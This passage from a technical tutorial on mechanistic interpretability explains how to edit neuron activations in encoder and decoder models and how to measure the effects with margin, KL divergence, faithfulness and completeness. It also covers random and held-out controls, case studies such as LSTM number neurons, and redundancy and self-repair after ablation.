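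The decoder computes new activations for every token it generates, so an edit there has to run inside the loop:

```
# Decoder edit: repeated during generation
states = run_encoder(source)                # no edit here
output = [start]
edited_positions = []
while output[-1] != end and len(output) < max_length:
    newest = len(output) - 1
    if should_edit(states, output):
        edited_positions.append(newest)

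    x = embed(output)
    for n in decoder_layers:
        x = x + masked_self_attention(n, x)
        x = x + attention_to_source(n, x, states)
        a = neurons(n, x)
        if n == chosen_layer:
            for p in edited_positions:
                for i in chosen_neurons:
                    a[p, i] = new_value[i]
        x = x + output_projection(n, a)
    output.append(best_token(scores(x[newest])))
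```

The function `should_edit` can return true at every step to control a property like the output language. To change a single verb, it has to return true only when the decoder is about to translate that verb, for example when attention to the source verb exceeds a threshold.

This version recomputes all positions at every step, so it must also repeat the earlier edits. Otherwise the decoder would recompute the original activations at those positions. Most software instead stores the results that attention needs from earlier tokens and computes only the newest position. An edit then needs to run only once at each chosen position, because later tokens use the stored results. If the system compares several partial translations, each needs its own edits and stored results. A decoder-only model stores its prompt the same way, so an edit made while it processes the prompt resembles an encoder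 edit because every generated token can use the result.

Decoder edits can also affect later words through the words they change. If an edit turns "apoyó" into "apoya", the decoder takes "apoya" as input for the rest of the sentence, and later verbs may follow it into the present tense even after the edit stops. Errors caused by the edit can affect later words in the same way, and they are more likely in longer sentences. If the edit has a 2% chance of causing an error at each step, and the steps are independent, a 30-word sentence has a 45% chance of at least one error.

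When an encoder edit changes an output word, that change can also affect the words that follow. To separate the edit's direct effect from the effect of the changed words, a researcher can run the edited and unedited models on the same fixed translation and compare their scores at each step. Any difference at a later word then comes from the edit, not from different earlier words. Letting the edited model generate freely afterwards shows how much the changed words add.

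## Testing whether the neurons cause the behaviour

After an edit, the researcher needs to measure how much the output changed and make comparisons that rule out other explanations. A worse output alone is weak evidence that the neurons cause the behaviour, since many edits make the output worse.

### Measuring the change

Most studies measure the margin, the probability of the right token, the KL divergence, or a score for the generated text. The KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If token $y$ has probability $p(y)$ in the ordinary run and $q(y)$ after the edit, the divergence is

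$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the edit changes nothing, and it grows as tokens the model favored lose probability. If the model was certain of a token and the edit lowers its probability to 50%, the KL divergence is 0.69.

These measures can give different results for the same edit. Suppose a model continues "The parents", and the margin is again between "are" and "is". Two different edits each halve the probability of "are".

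| Run | "are" | "is" | "were" | Other words | Margin | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.48 | 0 |
| Number edit | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.32 |
| Tense edit | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.575 | 0.10 | 2.48 | 0.24 |

The probability of "are" is the same after both edits, so it can't distinguish a change of number from a change of tense. The margin can distinguish them, because the tense edit lowers the probabilities of "are" and "is" by the same factor and so leaves the margin unchanged. The KL divergence is above zero after both edits, but it doesn't show which words became more likely.

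Measuring effects by probability can also hide neurons or other components that work against the right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested GPT-2 small, a decoder-only model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". They replaced the second "John" with "Mary" to remove the clue, then restored the original output of one attention head at a time. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

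One of the heads is known to lower the score of the right name. In the altered sentence, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring this head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The head's effect on the probability was −0.022, which did not reach the cut-off of −0.027, so only the margin detected it.

The choice of measure also affected where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, appeared to look up facts. Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers at the words that name a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". The total effect at the last token of the name was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the margin. A researcher using probability would therefore have a much stronger case that the last token is special.

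Zhang and Nanda recommend the margin for most purposes. It is unaffected by components that raise both candidates' scores equally, such as a head that makes all names more likely. Its main weakness is that the researcher must choose the rival word in advance. If an edit makes a third word the most likely, the margin may not change. KL divergence is a better choice when there is no obvious rival.

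Reporting the two logits separately shows how much an intervention raises one answer and how much it lowers the other, which their difference alone does not. Yavuz reported both for three small decoder-only models answering two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. He patched 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone, whose answer is "France". This raised the median logit of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7. Zeroing a separately chosen group of 12 neurons mostly affected the right answer, lowering its logit by 5.4 while raising the intermediate answer's by only 2.7.

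Scores on generated text are closest to what a user would experience, but they are coarse. Accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" stays the same if an edit lowers the right verb's margin over the wrong one from 5 to 0.1, but changes if the margin falls from 0.1 to −0.1. Rules for counting successes also cause errors. In Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz's patches made the intermediate answer's first token outscore the right answer's in 10 of 11 questions, but the generated text began with the intermediate answer in 9. The output "Liverpool, England" counted as a success, although it also contains the right answer, "England". Another output counted as a failure because it began with "Albert Einstein" and the expected string was "Einstein".

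For a translation model, it is best to measure the margin on a fixed translation and also read some freely generated ones to check that the sentences are still usable.

### Necessity, sufficiency, faithfulness and completeness

A group of neurons is necessary for an output if removing the group changes it. If $p$ is the ordinary next-token distribution and $p^{-G}$ is the distribution with group $G$ ablated, we can measure necessity as

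$$\mathrm{Nec}(G) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, p^{-G}\right),$$

where a large value means that the group matters. A group is sufficient if keeping it preserves the output when the researcher ablates the other neurons in a stated set $S$:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(G, S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, p^{\,G \mid S}\right).$$

A small value is a good result here. The claim that the neurons are sufficient depends on the choice of $S$, because everything outside $S$ continues to work normally. For example, five neurons may be sufficient when $S$ is one layer but useless when it is the whole model.

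Faithfulness and completeness express the same ideas as fractions of the model's normal performance. Arora and colleagues average the margin over many inputs in four conditions: with the model intact ($m_M$), with all the tested neurons ablated ($m_\varnothing$), with all but the group ablated ($m_G$), and with only the group ablated ($m_{-G}$). Then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m_G - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m_{-G} - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing}.$$

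The ideal faithfulness is 1 and, despite the name, the ideal completeness is 0, because removing the group should eliminate the behaviour.

For example, suppose a researcher tests 1,000 neurons and proposes that 20 of them determine the verb form. The margin is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.5 with all 1,000 neurons ablated, 3.3 with the other 980 ablated, and 1.2 with only the 20 ablated. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. The 20 neurons alone preserve 80% of the margin lost by ablating all 1,000, and the other 980 alone preserve 20%.

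If another 20 neurons could do the same job, ablating the first 20 might leave the margin at 3.3. Faithfulness would still be 0.8, but completeness would now also be 0.8. The researcher would have found neurons that are sufficient but not necessary, and testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed this.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found such a gap. It describes a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, and it measures faithfulness as the difference between the intact model's margin and the margin with those heads alone. The intact model's margin was 3.56, and the proposed heads came within 0.46 of it. A simpler set that left out several kinds of head scored better, coming within 0.1. But when the study removed the same heads from both the simpler set and the full model, the full model kept much more of its performance,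 so the simpler set was missing heads that the model can use.

The study's full criterion for completeness is that the proposed set and the model must remain similar when any part of the set is removed from both. The larger set appeared to meet this criterion when parts were removed at random. But a search for the worst case found removals that produced a gap of 3.09 between the set and the model, so the larger set was also incomplete.

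Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which examines how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt, a set of 189 attention heads produced a larger margin than the intact model, while a random set did much worse. This can happen when the ablation removes components that lower the right answer's score. A faithfulness score above 1 then suggests that the group leaves out part of what the model does, even though its answers look better.

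Faithfulness scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that they are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. A faithfulness of 0.8 therefore means little without the ablation value, the set of ablated neurons and the token positions.

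### Controls

Each control tests a different explanation for why an edit changed the output.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random neurons, in the same number and from the same layers | Any edit of this kind would have done as much |
| Neurons with large activations but little expected effect | The edit worked because it removed large activations |
| Values from inputs with other content | The neurons carry only what all the test inputs share |
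| Rephrased inputs | The effect depends on particular wording |
| Held-out inputs | The neurons were the lucky winners of a large search |
| Unrelated tasks | The edit damages the model in general |

Random neurons are the most common control, but one random group is not enough. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared neuron groups for 16 constructs with random groups of the same size. Most random groups did little damage when ablated, but a few did a lot because they included neurons that the model depends on heavily. A single random group will usually not be one of these few, so it will make the chosen group's effect look more unusual than it is.

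With many random groups, the researcher can compute how often chance does as well. If $b$ of $N$ random groups have at least as large an effect as the chosen group, the estimated probability is

$$\frac{b + 1}{N + 1}.$$

With 20 random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, barely below the usual limit of 0.05. *Calibrated concept profiles* used 320 random groups, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/321, or about 0.0031. That is just low enough for its 16 comparisons, since the strictest limit after a standard correction for multiple tests is 0.05/16, also about 0.0031. By the end of the model's training, eight of the 16 chosen groups did more damage than every random group.

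Random groups of neurons are a weak control for neurons with large activations, because most neurons are close to zero on any given input and zeroing them changes almost nothing. In his experiment on capital cities, Yavuz therefore also zeroed neurons that had large activations but a low estimated effect.

Values from other questions had almost no effect in that experiment, but the results for two-step questions were more mixed. Patching with the matching first step made the intermediate answer outscore the right one in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, and patching random neurons never did. Yavuz then patched the same neurons with values from a different two-step question, which contain nothing about France, and this removed 85% to 92% of the margin in the median case. So a large part of the effect could come from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "France". Measuring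 how much the logit of "France" rises under each patch would separate the two explanations.

Held-out inputs are necessary because a large search finds apparent effects even where there are none. Suppose 10,000 neurons have no effect, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The neuron with the highest measured effect will typically score about 0.39. On new inputs, its measured effect will be close to zero.

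Results on other kinds of sentence are harder to interpret, because a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the group fails to generalize. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) selected 5% of the connections in GPT-2 separately for two-person and three-person sentences. The connections selected on two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on two-person sentences and −0.62 on three-person sentences, but those selected on three-person sentences scored even lower on three-person sentences, at −0.85. A researcher who tests a group on a new kind of input should therefore also report the score of a group selected on that kind of input.

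Researchers can check whether an ablation affects only the intended behaviour by also testing the model on other tasks. If ablating supposed tense neurons also makes the model worse at arithmetic, the ablation probably removed something more general than tense. A closely related task is often more informative than a distant one, as with the French neurons whose removal also harmed answers in Spanish.

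### A prediction about where the damage will occur

A hypothesis is easier to test if it predicts a specific change, including where nothing should change. CS 221M's *interventions*, lecture slides from a Stanford course, illustrates this with a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$. The network computes

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x),$$

$$E = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 100A), \qquad F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100B),$$

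and outputs $E + F$. For $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 2, so $E$ is 5, $F$ is 0 and the output is 5. Zeroing $B$ turns $F$ back on, and the output becomes 8. The damage proves that $B$ matters but gives little idea of what it does.

Suppose we hypothesise that $A$ and $B$ together record which number is larger. If so, replacing their values with those from the input (8, 2), where $x$ is larger, should make the network choose $x$, even though $x$ is the smaller number in the original input. $A$ becomes 6 and $B$ becomes 0, so $E$ is 0, $F$ is 3 and the output is 3, as predicted. Few other hypotheses would predict this output.

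*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of reasoning to a recurrent language model with two layers of 650 neurons, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. The paper investigates how the model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches a distant verb. In "the boy near the cars greets", for example, the plural noun "cars" could mislead the model.

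The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, set each neuron to zero in turn, and counted how often the model preferred the right verb form. Setting either of two neurons to zero reduced accuracy the most. The table shows accuracy in percent, and a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence type | Intact model | Neuron 776 zeroed | Neuron 988 zeroed |
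|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Zeroing neuron 988 caused large drops in accuracy only for singular subjects, and zeroing neuron 776 did so only for plural ones. In the hardest sentences, accuracy fell to about the 50% expected from guessing, but neither edit did much harm when the verb directly followed its subject. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the sampling error for 600 sentences is only about two percentage points at 50% accuracy.

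The pattern suggests that the model has another way to handle short distances. Lakretz and colleagues found ten neurons that track the grammatical number of the most recent noun. Ablating them together harmed performance on the easy sentences more than ablating random groups of neurons did, based on 1,000 such groups. These neurons update when another noun appears, so they can't carry the subject's number past "cars".

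The network's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on ablation. Another neuron, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb. It has unusually strong connections to the two number neurons, whose forget gates stay open and input gates stay closed during that time. This would let them keep the subject's number while ignoring the nouns in between.

The results depended heavily on the choice of test sentences. On a mixed set of sentences from real text, zeroing the plural neuron lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing the singular neuron had no comparable effect. A researcher with only that test set would have found only the plural neuron. Accuracy can also miss smaller effects, since either edit could have weakened the model's preference for the right verb in the easy sentences without making it prefer the wrong one.

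### Six neurons that prepare for a vowel

Lakretz and colleagues started with a grammatical question and then looked for the neurons involved. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead first searched the decoder-only model Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together, which they call communities, and then examined what the groups do.

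Their method has four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, score every feed-forward neuron at the last token by activation times gradient, using the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network of links into tightly connected groups with a clustering algorithm. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep the groups with up to 128 neurons.
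4. Test each group for necessity and sufficiency on another ten million prompts.

Before testing, they set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. The sufficiency test leaves these neurons in place.

A group must meet three conditions to pass on a prompt. Ablating it must give a KL of at least 0.7, and keeping it while zeroing the other feed-forward neurons in the tested layers must give a KL of at most 0.2. For a token the model was certain of, these limits correspond to a remaining probability of about 50% and 82%. Finally, zeroing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons must give a KL of at least 0.7. Without this third condition, any group would look sufficient in a layer the prediction doesn't need.

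In the main example, after the word "an", six neurons in six layers favor words that begin with a vowel. The researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without first checking whether the group of neurons passed the test on them.

| Edit to the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Zero all but the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
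| Zero all but the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. The top word's average probability was 0.57 before any edit, so zeroing the chosen six removed most of it. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial", which can't follow "an". The chosen neurons matter less in fixed expressions such as "to give you an example", where other parts of the model can presumably supply the word.

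The group is also specific to this behaviour. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed all three tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

Ten of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the six layers are enough to preserve most predictions. However, the experiment left the model's other 26 feed-forward layers, all its attention layers and all earlier token positions intact, and these were still needed to compute that the sentence calls for a word like "essential". The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the six neurons provide nearly everything this prediction needs from those six layers at that token.

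The random control is also weak, since six neurons drawn from the thousands in each layer will mostly be inactive. Six other active neurons from the same layers would be a stricter comparison. Because KL doesn't measure which words gained probability, the claim about vowels depends on examples like "crucial". Comparing the total probability of all vowel-initial words before and after the edit would test it directly. The median KL of 4.99 is very large, so the effect isn't in doubt, but these weaknesses limit how precisely we can describe what the neurons do. Removing different subsets of the six shows that no single one is indispensable.

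### How much of the model such groups cover

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups, including some for closing parentheses, copying a name from earlier in the text and adding numbers. At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. The share was 8.7% when a single group had to pass in at least four layers together, and 3.3% when it had to pass in at least 12.

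For a random baseline, they swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved the size of every group and the layers it covered. They compared the real and shuffled groups directly in a smaller experiment, which used one million prompts to find the groups. The real groups passed on 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones on 2.91%. Shuffled groups probably pass this often because their neurons matter individually and because each group has many chances to pass, on different prompts and different sets of layers. The difference of about seven percentage points is better evidence for the groupings than the 10.3% is.

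A language model sorted groups from one of the six settings by type of behaviour, using only groups that passed on at least ten prompts. Completing common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42.3% of these groups and 31.3% of the prompts they covered, while retrieval and computation accounted for 2.9% of the prompts. Few groups dealt with grammar, but they covered 15.3% of the prompts because each one applies widely. The labels may contain errors, but they suggest that the method mostly finds local word choices.

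The search and the tests examine only the last token of the prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the digits where they appear, and the method cannot find them. This would be especially serious in translation. A number neuron like the one Bau and colleagues edited acts at a source word in the encoder, but the last-token method would examine only the decoder position that predicts the next word. Small groups of neurons may therefore explain more than the low coverage suggests, in this model or in others.

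### A checklist for published claims

These questions help in judging a claim that certain neurons cause a behaviour:

- Which value did the researchers write, and does the effect remain with another reasonable value?
- Could the measure change for a reason unrelated to the behaviour, such as a change of tense in a test of number?
- Does generated text confirm the result, and how did the researchers count a success?
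- How many random groups did they test, and did these match the chosen group in layer, number and size of activation?
- What happened when they wrote values from inputs with other content?
- Did they choose the neurons and test them on different inputs, including rephrasings?
- If the group is supposed to be sufficient, which layers, token positions and other neurons stayed intact?
- If the group is faithful, how much of the behaviour is left after its removal?
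- Did the hypothesis also predict where the edit would do no harm, and did unrelated tasks stay the same?
- On what share of inputs does the claim hold, and what share does a random baseline reach?

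## Redundant neurons and compensation after ablation

Ablating a neuron can leave the output unchanged even though the neuron helps to produce it. Suppose the margin is min(4, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons and both are 4. Setting either one to zero leaves the margin at 4, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. A researcher who ablated only one neuron at a time might conclude that neither matters.

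Activation times gradient can miss them too, because a small change in either activation doesn't change the margin when a + b is 8. Integrated gradients give each neuron a score of 2 if the researcher raises both activations from zero together.

These two neurons are redundant, meaning that both do the same job even before either is ablated. In self-repair, by contrast, a later part of the model changes its output because an earlier part is missing. For example, suppose the margin is a + b, where neuron b comes later and equals max(0, 4 − a). Neuron b is 0 while a is 4, and rises to 4 when a researcher sets a to zero.

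| Run | Margin with redundancy | Margin with self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4 | 4 |
| a set to zero | 4 | 4 |
| b set to zero | 4 | 4 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| a set to zero, b held at its value from the unedited run | 4 | 0 |

Only the last of the five runs distinguishes the two cases, because it prevents b from responding to the loss of a.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter decoder-only model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when they resample the layer's output and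 let all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

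Later feed-forward layers also compensated. Many of them lower the logit of the top answer in the unedited model, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their relative contributions depended on depth. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from feed-forward layers.

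The results concern whole layers, so they don't show how much compensation to expect after the loss of a single neuron. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that models develop backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units, but the results rule out that explanation because this model was trained without dropout.

### Self-repair after the loss of one attention head

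Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with smaller ablations and ordinary text. They resampled one attention head at a time in several families of decoder-only models and computed

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. When self-repair was averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, later parts of the model were found to compensate for many heads in the later layers.

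The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. An average of 60% would therefore be a poor estimate of the compensation in a particular sentence. Because compensation is usually incomplete, researchers can still measure an effect in most cases when they ablate an important component.

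### Compensation through normalization

Part of the compensation comes from layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head often shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head that affects the output only through the final normalization, Rushing and Nanda give the change as

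$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. Because of the 2% change in the divisor, the logit falls by only 0.21, which is less than half of the head's contribution.

The same formula applies to the margin. If the margin is 3 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, the terms are 0.06 and −0.51, and the margin falls by 0.45. The distortion is usually smaller for the margin than for a single logit, which is another reason to measure the margin. The rescaling also multiplies every logit by the same factor (setting aside learned constants), so it can't restore the original top answer if the ablation has changed it.

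The value that replaces the head's output also matters. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% when the output was resampled, 99% when it was replaced with its mean and 100% when it was set to zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, after limiting each token's figure to between 0% and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They advise treating it only as a sign that the mechanism is substantial.

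### Neurons that oppose an earlier signal

Individual neurons contribute to compensation after ablation through a mechanism called anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 4 to a logit and a later neuron that responds to it subtracts 2.8, for a combined contribution of 1.2. If a researcher removes the early component, the neuron's contribution also becomes 0. The logit therefore falls by only 1.2, even though the early component's direct effect was 4 and no backup has taken over.

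When an attention head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron in the final feed-forward layer that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered the logit less after the ablation. A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested.

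However, the neurons that compensate usually differ from token to token. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that around 40% of the layer's neurons change slightly and that these changes largely cancel out, so a short list of compensating neurons would leave out part of the response.

They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their account, the components that compensate always respond to the earlier signal in fixed proportion, rather than switching on when something is missing, and an ablation only reveals this response.

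To test this, they varied the signal gradually. Four decoder-only models judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false counterpart. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to values between those for the two statements, and described each value by a dose $\lambda$:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a' - a).$$

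Here $a$ is the neuron's normal activation, $a'$ is its activation on the counterpart, and $m$ is the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. If $a$ is 3 and $a'$ is 1, setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation would give a dose of −2, pushing the neuron well past its value for the opposite answer.

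For each later unit $r$, they measured its contribution to the verdict at different doses and fitted a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. If $\text{own}_r$ is −0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the unit contributes −1.5 in the unedited model, −0.5 at a dose of 0 and 0.5 at a dose of −1. A researcher who tested only the unedited model and a dose of −1 might conclude that the damage had switched the unit from opposing the answer to supporting it.

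Of the 81 units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. This is good evidence for a gradual response, and McGrath and colleagues also found roughly linear compensation. But Ahmad and colleagues tested the models on only one task and chose only units whose output weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The lines also describe averages over many prompts, so they are consistent with the large differences between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found. The response levels off at doses outside the range from −1 to 1, where the lines no longer fit.

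The two studies also differ on normalization, which explains at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues examined. This figure isn't directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues measured a margin on one task after editing one or two neurons, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit on general text after ablating a whole head.

### Finding a backup that looks inactive

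A backup can be almost impossible to recognize in an unedited run. In the self-repair example above, neuron b has an activation of 0, so zeroing it changes nothing, and its activation times its gradient is also 0. An irrelevant neuron can have the same scores. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score based only on a unit's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish backup units from irrelevant ones.

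Their solution is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the components that it might replace. If $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the output, the score of candidate $u$ after the removal of group $G$ is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated after } G) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated alone}).$$

In the example, ablating b has no effect in the intact model but lowers the margin by 4 once a has been ablated. Ablating an irrelevant neuron has no effect in either case.

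They tested the growth score on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight known backup heads compensate for the loss, and removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If we pick one backup and one other head at random, the growth score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the growth score doesn't simply pick out heads that become important after any damage.

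The researchers then removed the three main heads while holding the heads selected by the score at their original outputs. The margin fell sharply (last row of the table above), which confirms that the selected heads were compensating for the removed ones.

The experiments cover only 141 candidate attention heads. Ablating every neuron of a large model twice would take far more runs. A gradient-based version of the comparison did almost as well on the heads, at 93.8%, and would be far more practical for neurons, but it is not yet clear whether it is as accurate for them.

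### One group that tolerates losses and one that doesn't

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons that favor a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They used 100 prompts on which the whole group had passed their tests, and zeroed the other feed-forward neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. The table shows the KL divergence from the normal prediction, averaged over the prompts.

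| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six (2, 5, 8, 12, 13, 14) | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12, 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8, 13 | 2.20 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect on its own. Keeping only that neuron reduces the KL from 4.56 to 0.68, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore make all six look equally unimportant. Keeping one at a time would show how much the layer-14 neuron can do, but not that the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it.

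Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. Layer order supports this for the layer-14 neuron. The other five neurons are in earlier layers, so ablating it doesn't change their activations, and any compensation they provide can't come from self-repair among them. Layers after 14 could still compensate. The layer-5 neuron is harder to interpret because it may promote vowels directly or by changing the activations of later neurons in the group.

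The same test gave the opposite result for seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 that copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model was certain of a token, a KL of 7.37 means the token's probability fell to about 0.06%. This neuron is in the group's first layer, so the other six may depend on its output. Removing it while holding the other six at their original values would show whether the removal does damage directly or by changing those neurons.

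Even a much larger ablation can leave the cause of a small effect uncertain. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) had the decoder-only model LLaMA3-8B spell words letter by letter and ablated the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position. Accuracy fell only modestly for the first two letters, but more from the third onwards. They suggest that neurons for later letters compensate for the loss of those for earlier ones. Alternatively, predicting the first letter may depend less on these neurons, since a classifier could predict it from the word's embedding alone with over 80% accuracy. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

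### Different neurons that change the same answer

Redundancy also affects interventions that push the model towards another answer. In his patching experiment on two-step questions, Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 patched neurons for every question. An answer flips if patching makes the model rank the intermediate answer, such as "France", above the final answer, "Paris".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
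|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1–6 (median 4) | 1–8 (median 2) | 1–7 (median 2) |
| Flipped answers for which subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

In more than half of the 28 cases where the patch changed the answer, two separate subsets of the 12 neurons could each change it alone, so a successful patch does not show that all 12 were necessary.

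Whether such alternatives exist may depend mostly on the model's initial confidence. In most cases, a subset's effect was about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Suppose, for simplicity, that effects add fully and that six neurons each lower the margin by 1. If the margin is 2, any three of them make it negative, so the six contain two separate groups that each suffice. If the margin is 4, five are needed, and any two groups of five share at least four neurons, so the same six neurons offer no separate alternatives.

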